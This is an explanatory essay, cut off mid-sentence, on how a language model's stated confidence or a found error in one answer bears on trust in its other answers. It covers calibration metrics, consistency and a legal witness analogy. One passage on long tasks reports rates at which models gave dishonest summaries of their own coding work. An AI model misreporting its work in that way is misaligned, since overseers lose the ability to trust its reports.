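# Whether a model's confidence in one answer should change trust in its other answers

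## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Language models answer questions on almost any subject, and users can check only a few of the answers, so they may have to use what they learn about one answer as evidence about others. If a model expresses doubt about one date, or gets one name wrong, its other answers may deserve less trust, the same trust, or sometimes more. Researchers have studied parts of this problem under headings such as calibration, consistency and hallucination (fluent output that is false). The same problem arises for any learned predictor that answers many questions, such as a program that reads medical scans.

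Suppose a user asks a model five questions about an obscure eighteenth-century clockmaker and also asks it to multiply 17 by 24. The model names the town where the clockmaker was born and says that he was born in 1728, began his apprenticeship in 1742 and died in 1790. It gives 408 for the multiplication. It says that he opened his own workshop "probably around 1761, though the records are unclear". Which of the other five answers should the user now trust less?

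Trusting an answer "less" requires a baseline, because the user had reasons for caution before the model hedged. Dates in an obscure person's life are hard for a language model, while short multiplications are fairly easy. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the rest of the training data, from systematic ones such as arithmetic. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove for a simplified setting that after its first stage of training, a model's error rate on facts is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

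None of that depends on the hedge. The discount on an answer is the part of the user's distrust that a sign about a different answer causes:

discount on B = P(B is right) − P(B is right, given the sign about A)

If the user gave the birth year a 60% chance of being right before reading the hedge and 50% afterwards, the discount is ten percentage points. If they gave 408 a 99% chance both times, its discount is zero. The discount can also be negative. A user who had never seen this model hedge might take "probably around 1761" as evidence that it marks its guesses, and so slightly increase their trust in 1728, which it gave without a hedge.

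### Doubt, error and contradiction

A user might question a model's other answers because the model expressed doubt about one, because one turned out to be wrong, or because two contradict each other. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these signs. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, rather than as any wrong or uncertain output. The paper also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four reported having done so.

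The clockmaker's biographer has the model's stated doubt, but the answer it accompanies may still be right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), once in full and once without the person or thing the question was about. They then looked for hedges that the models had added unprompted. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The error rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because half of the prompts lacked information that the question needed and the reasoning models ran at their lowest setting. The weakness of hedges as a warning is a more useful finding than the error rates.

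A found error is a different kind of evidence. Suppose the model gives 1790 as the year the clockmaker died, and the user then finds 1787 in a parish register. The register shows that the answer was wrong, however sure or unsure the model sounded, but not why. Kim and colleagues sort confident errors by asking the same question again with different wording, instructions and settings for picking words. If any variant brings out the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the model could produce the fact but did not. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty either, they call it a confabulation, and the fact is probably missing or out of reach. The label depends on how many variants the researcher tries, though in their tests it stabilized after about ten rewordings. The user has tried none, and so cannot yet tell which kind of error 1790 is.

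A model can also get an answer wrong when it gave that answer with low confidence, which is less surprising. If a model gives ten answers at 60% confidence each, about four of them should be wrong.

A user can spot a contradiction without checking a register. If the model had put the birth in 1728 and the start of the apprenticeship in 1725, the user would know that at least one date was wrong, but not which. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. At least two of these had to be wrong, and in fact all three were, since his birthday is in autumn. Contradictions also occur on questions that don't involve obscure facts. In ten separate trials, the same model counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK",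 which has one.

### How a model produces an answer

How much any of these signs tells us about other answers depends partly on what the answers have in common, and that depends on how a model produces them. A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the steps. The program turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a long series of computations, called layers, in which information flows from earlier tokens to later ones. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text. Apart from chance in that choice, the result depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusted and ordinary use does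 not change. The procedure by itself produces a plausible continuation without looking up verified facts, so a fluent and confident answer can still be wrong, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains.

Each new conversation starts from the same weights, with no memory of earlier prompts. If the user asks when the clockmaker was born in one conversation and when he died in another, the same weights produce both dates, but the model has no access to the first date when it computes the second.

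That is the default for the bare model, and companies add memory to it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes direct access to Claude models as stateless by default, so a developer's program resends the whole conversation with every request. In the Claude app, memory is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off for Team and Enterprise, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that writes notes from past chats and supplies them as context to new ones. The model receives these notes as additional text, and its weights don't change. A mistake from one conversation may then be included in the prompt for a later one, so two conversations that look separate may be connected.

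### How far a loss of trust might reach

The narrowest range is a single response. If the user asked all six questions in one message, the model had already written the workshop date into the text from which it computed the date of death, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports that 128 of 600 responses contained a wrong fact followed by at least one claim that built on it. The count alone does not show that the later claims would otherwise have been right. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues named a related pattern *hallucination snowballing*. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes it as a model committing early and then fluently defending what it could recognise as false in isolation.

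A wider range covers all answers on the same topic. The user might ask about the clockmaker in five separate conversations, with memory off, so that the model sees none of its other answers as it writes each one. The answers still share the model's weights, and through them whatever the training data held about him. But "topic" is vague, because the doubtful workshop date could be grouped with everything about this clockmaker, with minor craftsmen of his century, or with dates of any kind, and the user would doubt different answers depending on the grouping.

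The widest range is everything the model says, including the multiplication, a translation it made last week, and the code it will write tomorrow, all of which comes from one set of weights. A user can ask about any of the signs at any of these ranges, and the answers may differ. For example, a contradiction inside one reply might be a reason to trust the rest of that reply less but have no bearing on the multiplication answer, 408.

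### The vocabulary

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives, in words or numbers, that one of its answers is right, as in "I am 80% sure he died in 1790" or, less exactly, "probably around 1761". It differs from the probabilities the model computes for each token, which readers of its text never see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating the two as interchangeable, since either can be reliable when the other is not. Self-assessment is the wider term for any signal from the model about whether its answer is right, including token probabilities.

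Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers a model gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right. It belongs to a collection of answers and cannot belong to one. The date 1790 is right or wrong, and no confidence attached to it alone could be well or badly calibrated. (Joint calibration, a stricter property, requires the match to survive once the model's confidence in its other answers is known too.)

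Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A model that states 90% on every answer that proves right and 40% on every answer that proves wrong discriminates perfectly. A model can be calibrated and have no discrimination, for example if it states 80% on each of 100 answers and gets 80 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers at that confidence | Right |
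|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Graded | 95% | 80 | 76 |
| Graded | 20% | 20 | 4 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the flat model's confidence doesn't help someone with time to check only twenty answers choose which ones to check. Picking at random, they will catch about four of its twenty errors. With the graded model, they can check the twenty answers given 20% confidence and catch sixteen. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the point about calibration with a model that always states 70%, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends measuring discrimination separately for this reason.

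A model can also sort its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly and still be badly overconfident on the errors, as it would be if it stated 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one. The unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues coded sorted answers poorly. When a wrong answer and a right one were picked at random, the wrong one was worded more doubtfully 56% of the time, counting ties as half, while chance would give 50%.

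Consistency is giving the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the same question. For example, a consistent model asked ten times for the clockmaker's year of birth gives 1728 each time. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks. Total scores usually changed only modestly because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but the share of questions on which a model switched between right and wrong reached more than 23%.

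A consistent answer can still be wrong. If the register gives 1731, the model was wrong all ten times. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, measured how often a model repeats a wrong answer to questions designed to mislead it. Many of the questions were about familiar words that a document defines in a special way. They withheld the definitions and put 761 such questions to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which got 229 wrong. They then drew ten more answers to each question. On 93 of the 229, all ten repeated the same wrong answer, and a majority vote among the ten was wrong on 142. Everyday questions will produce fewer of these stable errors, but the results show that repeating a question can fail to expose a wrong answer.

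Answers to different questions are coherent if they could all be true together, and probabilities are coherent if they fit a single probability distribution. For example, a birth in 1728, an apprenticeship in 1742 and a death in 1790 are coherent. A 70% chance that a workshop opened before 1765 and a 50% chance that it opened in 1765 or later are not, because the two must add up to 100%. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) applies a similar test to the probabilities that models give for a statement being true and for it being false. When the models were shown relevant evidence, the two probabilities were exactly coherent in 215 of 288 pairs for a Qwen model and 210 of 288 for a Llama model. These figures don't measure accuracy, because an invented life with its dates in a sensible order is as coherent as a real one.

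A belief store is a single body of information that a system consults and corrects whenever it answers, whatever the wording or setting. In a shop's customer database, for example, correcting one address changes the invoice, the parcel label and the reminder letter. If a model had a belief store, correcting the clockmaker's birth year to 1731 would also change the age at death it gives, however the user asked. Herrmann and Levinstein set a related requirement, uniformity, which is that anything inside a model that counts as a belief should represent truth in the same way across subjects. They leave open whether language models contain anything that meets their requirements.

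### Three views

If one failure should lower trust in everything, the biographer should discount all five remaining answers, including 408, because any sign of unreliability is evidence about the model as a whole. If each answer stands alone, the biographer should go by the confidence attached to each one, and the hedge on 1761 shouldn't affect trust in the others. If shared causes matter, the biographer should discount only the answers that could be wrong because of whatever caused the doubt about 1761, which may include the clockmaker's other dates but not the multiplication.

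## How a model's assessment of its own answers is measured

Judging each of a model's answers by the confidence attached to it works only if that confidence is a reasonable guide to whether the answer is right. Researchers have several ways of getting a confidence score from a model, and these can disagree about the same answer. A finding that a model can or can't recognise its errors therefore depends partly on the method used.

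### Ways to obtain a confidence score

A model computes a probability for every possible next token. If a question has four lettered options, the probabilities for A, B, C and D can serve as the model's confidence in each option. Free-form answers are harder to score this way because the same answer can be worded differently. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that "Washington" and a longer phrase naming George Washington split the probability of a single answer. A low probability may therefore reflect the number of good wordings rather than doubt about the answer. Companies also often withhold these probabilities from users of their commercial models.

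Asking for confidence as a number, such as a percentage after each answer, works with any chat model. But the number is generated text, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that such numbers imitate the way people write about certainty in the training data. Small models are especially poor at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that their token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better.

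Better information may exist inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. It found well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction in these numbers and stated confidence along another, almost at right angles to it. (Whether a stated number also reveals a belief is a further question.)

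P(True) is the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is true. The researcher shows the model the question and the answer "1790", asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the token probability of A. The reply is a single letter, so its probability isn't split among several wordings. But models tend to rate their own answers as plausible and have no explicit way to tell their own text from someone else's. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

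P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a prediction made before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to their models and trained it to predict, from the question alone, what share of 30 sampled answers would be right. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall of fame.

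Because P(IK) is assigned to a question rather than to an answer, it can't show which of two answers to that question is wrong. It may also measure how hard the question is for any model. To test this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability but different training data on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only A got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. Model B's average was 47.7% on the questions only B got right and 40.9% on those only A got right. P(IK) therefore partly reflected what the particular model knew, but the gap was only about six percentage points.

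A researcher can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measure how far the answers agree. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, drew five answers to each prompt and computed their entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p), where p is the share of samples that gave a particular answer

Five identical answers have an entropy of zero, a four-to-one split about 0.50, and five different answers about 1.61. For free-form replies, researchers first group answers that mean the same thing, then calculate the entropy across the groups, which they call semantic entropy. Neither measure requires access to the model's internals. Answers vary somewhat even on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of getting easy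 questions right every time. Agreement measures only how consistently the model gives an answer.

The last method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. A probe can use information that doesn't appear in the model's text. It needs access to the activations and training answers labeled right or wrong, and it may not recognize errors in answers unlike those it was trained on.

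### Three scores from ten answers

Three measures are standard for judging any of these signals. All three need an answer key, unlike tests of coherence, which compare answers only with each other. Suppose the biographer checks ten answers against the parish register:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
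| 4 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| 5 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 6 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| 8 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| 9 | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| 10 | 30% | No | 0.09 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence in group − share right in group|

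Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the share of answers at each confidence level. For example, a model gives ten answers, four at 90% confidence, four at 60% and two at 30%. Three of the four answers at 90% are right, so the gap at that level is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. Two of the answers at 60% and one of the answers at 30% are right, so the gaps at those levels are 0.10 and 0.20. The ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14.

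The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the answers are grouped. If the biographer puts all ten answers in one group, the average confidence is 66%, 60% of the answers are right, and the ECE falls to 0.06, because the underconfidence at 30% cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Researchers group answers differently, so ECEs from different papers may not be comparable.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

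Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

The squared errors in the table add up to 2.46, so the score is 0.246. Lower scores are better. Answer 4, a confident mistake, contributes a third of the total. A model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected squared error from stating a confidence of p is 0.6 × (1 − p)² + 0.4 × p², which is smallest when p is 60%.

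AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all right–wrong pairs

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (11 + 4) ÷ 24 = 0.625. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 56% that Sadi and colleagues found for unprompted hedges is an AUROC of 0.56.

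These measures can rank models differently. A model that stated 60% for all ten answers would have an ECE of zero and a slightly better Brier score (0.24), but an AUROC of only 0.5.

Researchers can also correct a model's confidence afterwards, using a rule called a calibration map. If the biographer reads every 90% as 75%, and every 60% or 30% as 50%, the ECE on these ten answers falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.225, while the AUROC stays at 0.625. This map fits the ten answers perfectly because the biographer derived it from them, and it may not fit the next ten.

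### What Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied language models with up to 52 billion weights, mostly before any training as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with size. Small changes of format, such as replacing the last option with "none of the above", could reduce both accuracy and calibration. Models trained further to be helpful and harmless looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment that made all their probabilities less extreme largely fixed this on three different tests.

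The P(IK) results bear more directly on whether confidence carries over. The researchers trained one version of the largest model's P(IK) on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. They tested both on all four subjects and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that neither had trained on.

| Test | Trivia-only AUROC | Trivia-only Brier | Broader training AUROC | Broader training Brier |
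|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia ranked questions by difficulty very well (0.928), but its probabilities were wrong, with a Brier score more than four times that of the version with broader training. Its confidence scores on new tasks were mostly too low, and on story completion it gave low scores to nearly everything. A user could still have used the arithmetic scores to decide which answers to check first, but shouldn't have read a score of 40% as a 40% chance of being correct.

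### Frontier models in 2026

More recent models can state fairly good probabilities when asked. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would give 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the test.

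Low Brier scores partly reflect accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was lower, which means its confidence also helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. On questions whose answers they had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence even though their guesses were right more often than that. Flash-Lite was most overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books.

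Claude Opus 4.6 looks much less well calibrated on harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which covers 2,500 difficult academic questions, reports a variant of ECE that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale's figures for February 2026 had Opus 4.6 getting 34.4% right with a calibration error of 46 percentage points. On the December 2026 leaderboard, the most accurate model got 54.8% right with an error of 39 points, and the runner-up got 46.5% right with an error of only 20.

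Some of this overconfidence probably comes from how the exam was built. Its makers accepted questions only if several leading models did badly on them, which would favour questions that produce confident mistakes. The answer key also has errors. The same article cites an investigation suggesting that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that is justifiably confident looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Still, the contrast with ConfidenceBench shows that it's risky to call a model "well calibrated" without naming the questions it was tested on.

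Another way to test self-assessment is to see whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models answer wrongly instead of refusing or admitting ignorance. Claude Fable 5 came first on the firm's measure of factual recall but only 15th on this one, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Google's then unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4.2%, among models that got at least 45% of questions right. This rate shows how well a model decides when to answer, but it doesn't distinguish an answer given at 95% confidence from one given at 60%.

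### Whether calibration carries over to another subject

Suppose the biographer has found that a model's confidence is accurate for dates. The evidence is mixed on whether they can then rely on its confidence in translations, but it mostly suggests that they should check its accuracy there too.

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained separate probes on 16 sets of questions and tested each probe on the other sets. Most probes worked on their own set but did little better than chance on the others. The exceptions were probes trained on mathematics problems or factual questions, which often worked on other sets of the same kind. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found no stable benefit from transferring probes between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

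A calibration map or confidence threshold fitted on one set of questions does not always work on another set, even in the same subject. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted calibration maps on GSM8K and GSMHard, two sets of mathematics problems. The maps from GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard, but those from GSMHard generally made it worse on GSM8K. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested the reuse of a confidence threshold below which a system declines to answer. With a threshold taken from one set of general-knowledge questions, the system declined every question in another set.

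Other methods carried over better. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) trained a probe on trivia and found that it performed almost as well on science questions and on a second set of factual questions. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate model to estimate confidence and reports that it carried over between less similar tasks, from mathematical reasoning to factual questions. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that calibration often carried over reasonably well, especially between tasks that need similar reasoning.

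*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) offers one explanation for these differences. Its calibration maps helped on every pairing of three question sets, and sometimes a map from another set worked better than one from the same set. The paper attributes this to the model's errors running in the same direction across sets. If a model is overconfident on two sets, a map that lowers its confidence will help on both. By the same reasoning, that map would do harm where the model was already underconfident.

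The type of signal also matters. In that study, semantic uncertainty, which is based on agreement among samples, carried over best. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

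That average combined two kinds of prediction. Confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions it followed how strongly the model favoured one option, whether or not that option was right. For example, when a Qwen model was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with how strongly it favoured one option and 0.81 with its accuracy. It was also highly confident on many questions that it consistently got wrong.

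Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns how accurate it is on familiar subjects much as an outside observer would, by seeing how it has done on similar questions, and that this record is of little use on other subjects. On an unfamiliar subject, the model can still judge its answer by how strongly it favours one option. The models they tested were small and answered without working through any reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently. If the pattern holds, though, a model's confidence outside the subjects it was calibrated on mainly measures how strongly it favours its answer.

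### Errors that a model repeats

Arana and colleagues tested two GPT-4o and two Claude 4.5 models and found that disagreement among five sampled answers helped identify wrong answers, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.80. This measure worked best on instructions with a strict format (0.96) and less well on multiple-choice questions (0.66) and mathematics problems (0.68).

Repeated sampling fails to detect an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew larger, their inconsistent errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.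 Repeated sampling therefore misses a greater share of the errors that larger models make.

They then tested how well several methods could tell each type of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
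| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy loses the most accuracy, dropping from the best method that needs no training to slightly worse than chance. This happens because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, the most trustworthy score possible. A right answer can at best tie with it, and right answers that vary a little are rated less trustworthy. The probe also loses accuracy, which suggests that a model's activations are often similar when it is firmly wrong and when it is right.

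The method in the last row adds evidence from a different model. Tan and colleagues passed the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. This helps because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

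Researchers at MIT developed a version that needs no probe, described in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* (2026). They measure how much a model's answer differs in meaning from the answers of a small group of other models, and add this to the disagreement among the model's own samples. Choosing models from different companies worked better than the more complex selection methods they tried. Across ten tasks, including question answering, translation and mathematics, the combined measure identified unreliable answers better than either part alone, often with fewer queries than repeated sampling needs. The comparison between models worked best on questions with a single right answer, such as the year of the clockmaker's birth, but it can't expose a mistake that all the models share.

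### Confidence under challenge

The biographer could challenge the model instead of sampling again, by replying that another source gives a different year and seeing whether the model backs down. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled version in which the objection came from a supposed second model instead of the user. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded the token probability of the chosen option. They then gave the model the second model's choice and accuracy, and asked for a final answer. They showed the model its own first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

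Seeing its first answer made a model more confident in that answer, even when the model received no advice. For Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, seeing the answer raised confidence by about 21 percentage points. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not.

Opposing advice had the reverse effect, and the models overreacted to it. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

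(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence by 2.58 times as much as this rule requires, on average. At that rate, its confidence in the example would fall to about 37% and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma changed its confidence by almost the right amount. Gemma overreacted even when the adviser was only 50% accurate, which the prompt had stated was random chance. In that case, it switched answers more often than not if its initial confidence was below about 77%.

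GPT-4o showed both effects. A model might react differently to an objection from a user than to one from another model, and a newer model might react differently to either. But if the model abandons 1790 as soon as the biographer questions it, that is weak evidence that 1790 was wrong. Asking about the date in a new conversation, without the objection or the earlier answer, would be a better test.

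### Reports on long work

When a model spends hours on a programming or research task, its closing summary is also a self-assessment. ECE is hard to compute for these summaries because they usually contain many claims with no probabilities attached, and checking the claims may mean repeating the work. Testers instead compare the summary with what the model did.

One measure is how often a model gives dishonest summaries of its own coding work. In Anthropic's own tests, the rate was 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6, according to the system card cited in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026).

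These figures cover only summaries of coding work. A low rate there doesn't show that the same model will report as honestly on a research project, so a user would need to check its research reports separately.

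## The view that one failure should lower trust in every answer

Checking a model separately on each kind of work takes time, so a user might prefer the simpler rule of trusting it less about everything once it fails at one thing. The argument for this rule is that all the answers come from the same source, the model's weights. Courts have long applied a similar rule to witnesses, though many now limit it.

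### The witness maxim

English courts were using the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (roughly, a witness who is false about one matter is false about all) by the treason trials of the late seventeenth century, and it is probably older. At first it obliged jurors to presume that a witness who had lied in testimony was unreliable in general. The oath helps explain why. Fisher's *The jury's rise as lie detector* describes how early criminal courts relied on the oath's perceived divine power to make people tell the truth, and presumed that sworn evidence was true. If a witness lied anyway, the oath was no longer a reason to believe the rest of the testimony.

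By the early nineteenth century, English judges were telling jurors that they could draw this conclusion but didn't have to. American courts still disagree about when it is fair. In *Li v. Eric Holder, Jr*, a federal appeals court ruling, Bea (2013) defends the maxim. Enying Li had sought asylum in the United States on the grounds that Chinese police had detained her for attending a home church and that she had undergone a forced abortion. She testified that she was too new to the church for baptism, which required six to twelve months' attendance, but also that she had attended for nineteen months. The immigration judge disbelieved her about the church, and an appeals board held that this damaged her credibility about the abortion too. The court agreed, since her own testimony was the only evidence for either claim.

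Bea restricts the maxim to deliberate falsehoods about important matters. A witness who is honestly mistaken about one thing can still be believable about others, but someone who lies under oath has little credibility on any subject. An Alabama court made the same distinction in *Childs v. State*, which requires that the falsity come "from design, and not from mere mistake".

Posner (2007), in *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*, calls the maxim a "discredited doctrine". An immigration judge had disbelieved Henry Kadia, an asylum seeker from Cameroon, partly because his written statement and a supporting affidavit both spelled "diehard" as "die heart". The judge suspected forgery, but the spelling is common in Cameroon. Posner points out that witnesses constantly misspeak and exaggerate, so few trials would reach a judgment if every slip discredited a witness's entire testimony. He makes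 an exception for slips that show the witness is a liar or has a completely unreliable memory. The memory exception matters for language models because it doesn't require dishonesty.

Fleszar (2017), in *Finding Firm Ground*, lists five limits that another federal appeals court has set on the maxim. One is that false evidence doesn't undermine other evidence that has independent support. That would protect the answer 408, which the clockmaker's biographer can confirm with a calculator. Another is that a judge can't apply the maxim to people who had no reason to know their evidence was false. That would excuse many of a model's factual errors, provided that nothing inside the model marked them as wrong.

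English judges warn juries that people may lie about one matter out of shame, panic or misplaced loyalty and still tell the truth about others. The maxim holds only if all of a witness's statements depend on the same disposition and one lie is enough to reveal it.

### One reliability for every answer

The same reasoning can be put in terms of probability, without any mention of lying. Suppose the biographer thinks that a model is one of two kinds. A reliable model gets 95% of its answers right, whatever the subject, and an unreliable one gets 60% right. The biographer thinks the model is four times as likely to be reliable as unreliable, which makes the chance that it is reliable 80%. Before checking anything, they expect any given answer to be right with a probability of

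0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 88%

They then find that 1790 is wrong. A reliable model makes an error 5% of the time and an unreliable one 40% of the time, so Bayes' rule gives

new odds that the model is reliable = 4 × (0.05 ÷ 0.40) = 0.5

The chance that the model is reliable has fallen from 80% to one third. The expected accuracy of any other answer is now

⅓ × 0.95 + ⅔ × 0.60 ≈ 72%

The discount is therefore about 16 percentage points, and it applies to 408 as much as to the clockmaker's year of birth.

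| What the biographer has checked | Chance that the model is reliable | Expected accuracy of another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 88% |
| One right answer | 86% | 90% |
| One wrong answer | 33% | 72% |
| Two wrong answers | 6% | 62% |

An error changes trust much more than a right answer does, because both kinds of model are right more often than wrong. After one error, the biographer would need to find five right answers to bring the odds back to at least 4 to 1.

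The size of the discount depends on how unsure the biographer was about the model's reliability to begin with. For any set of possible reliabilities,

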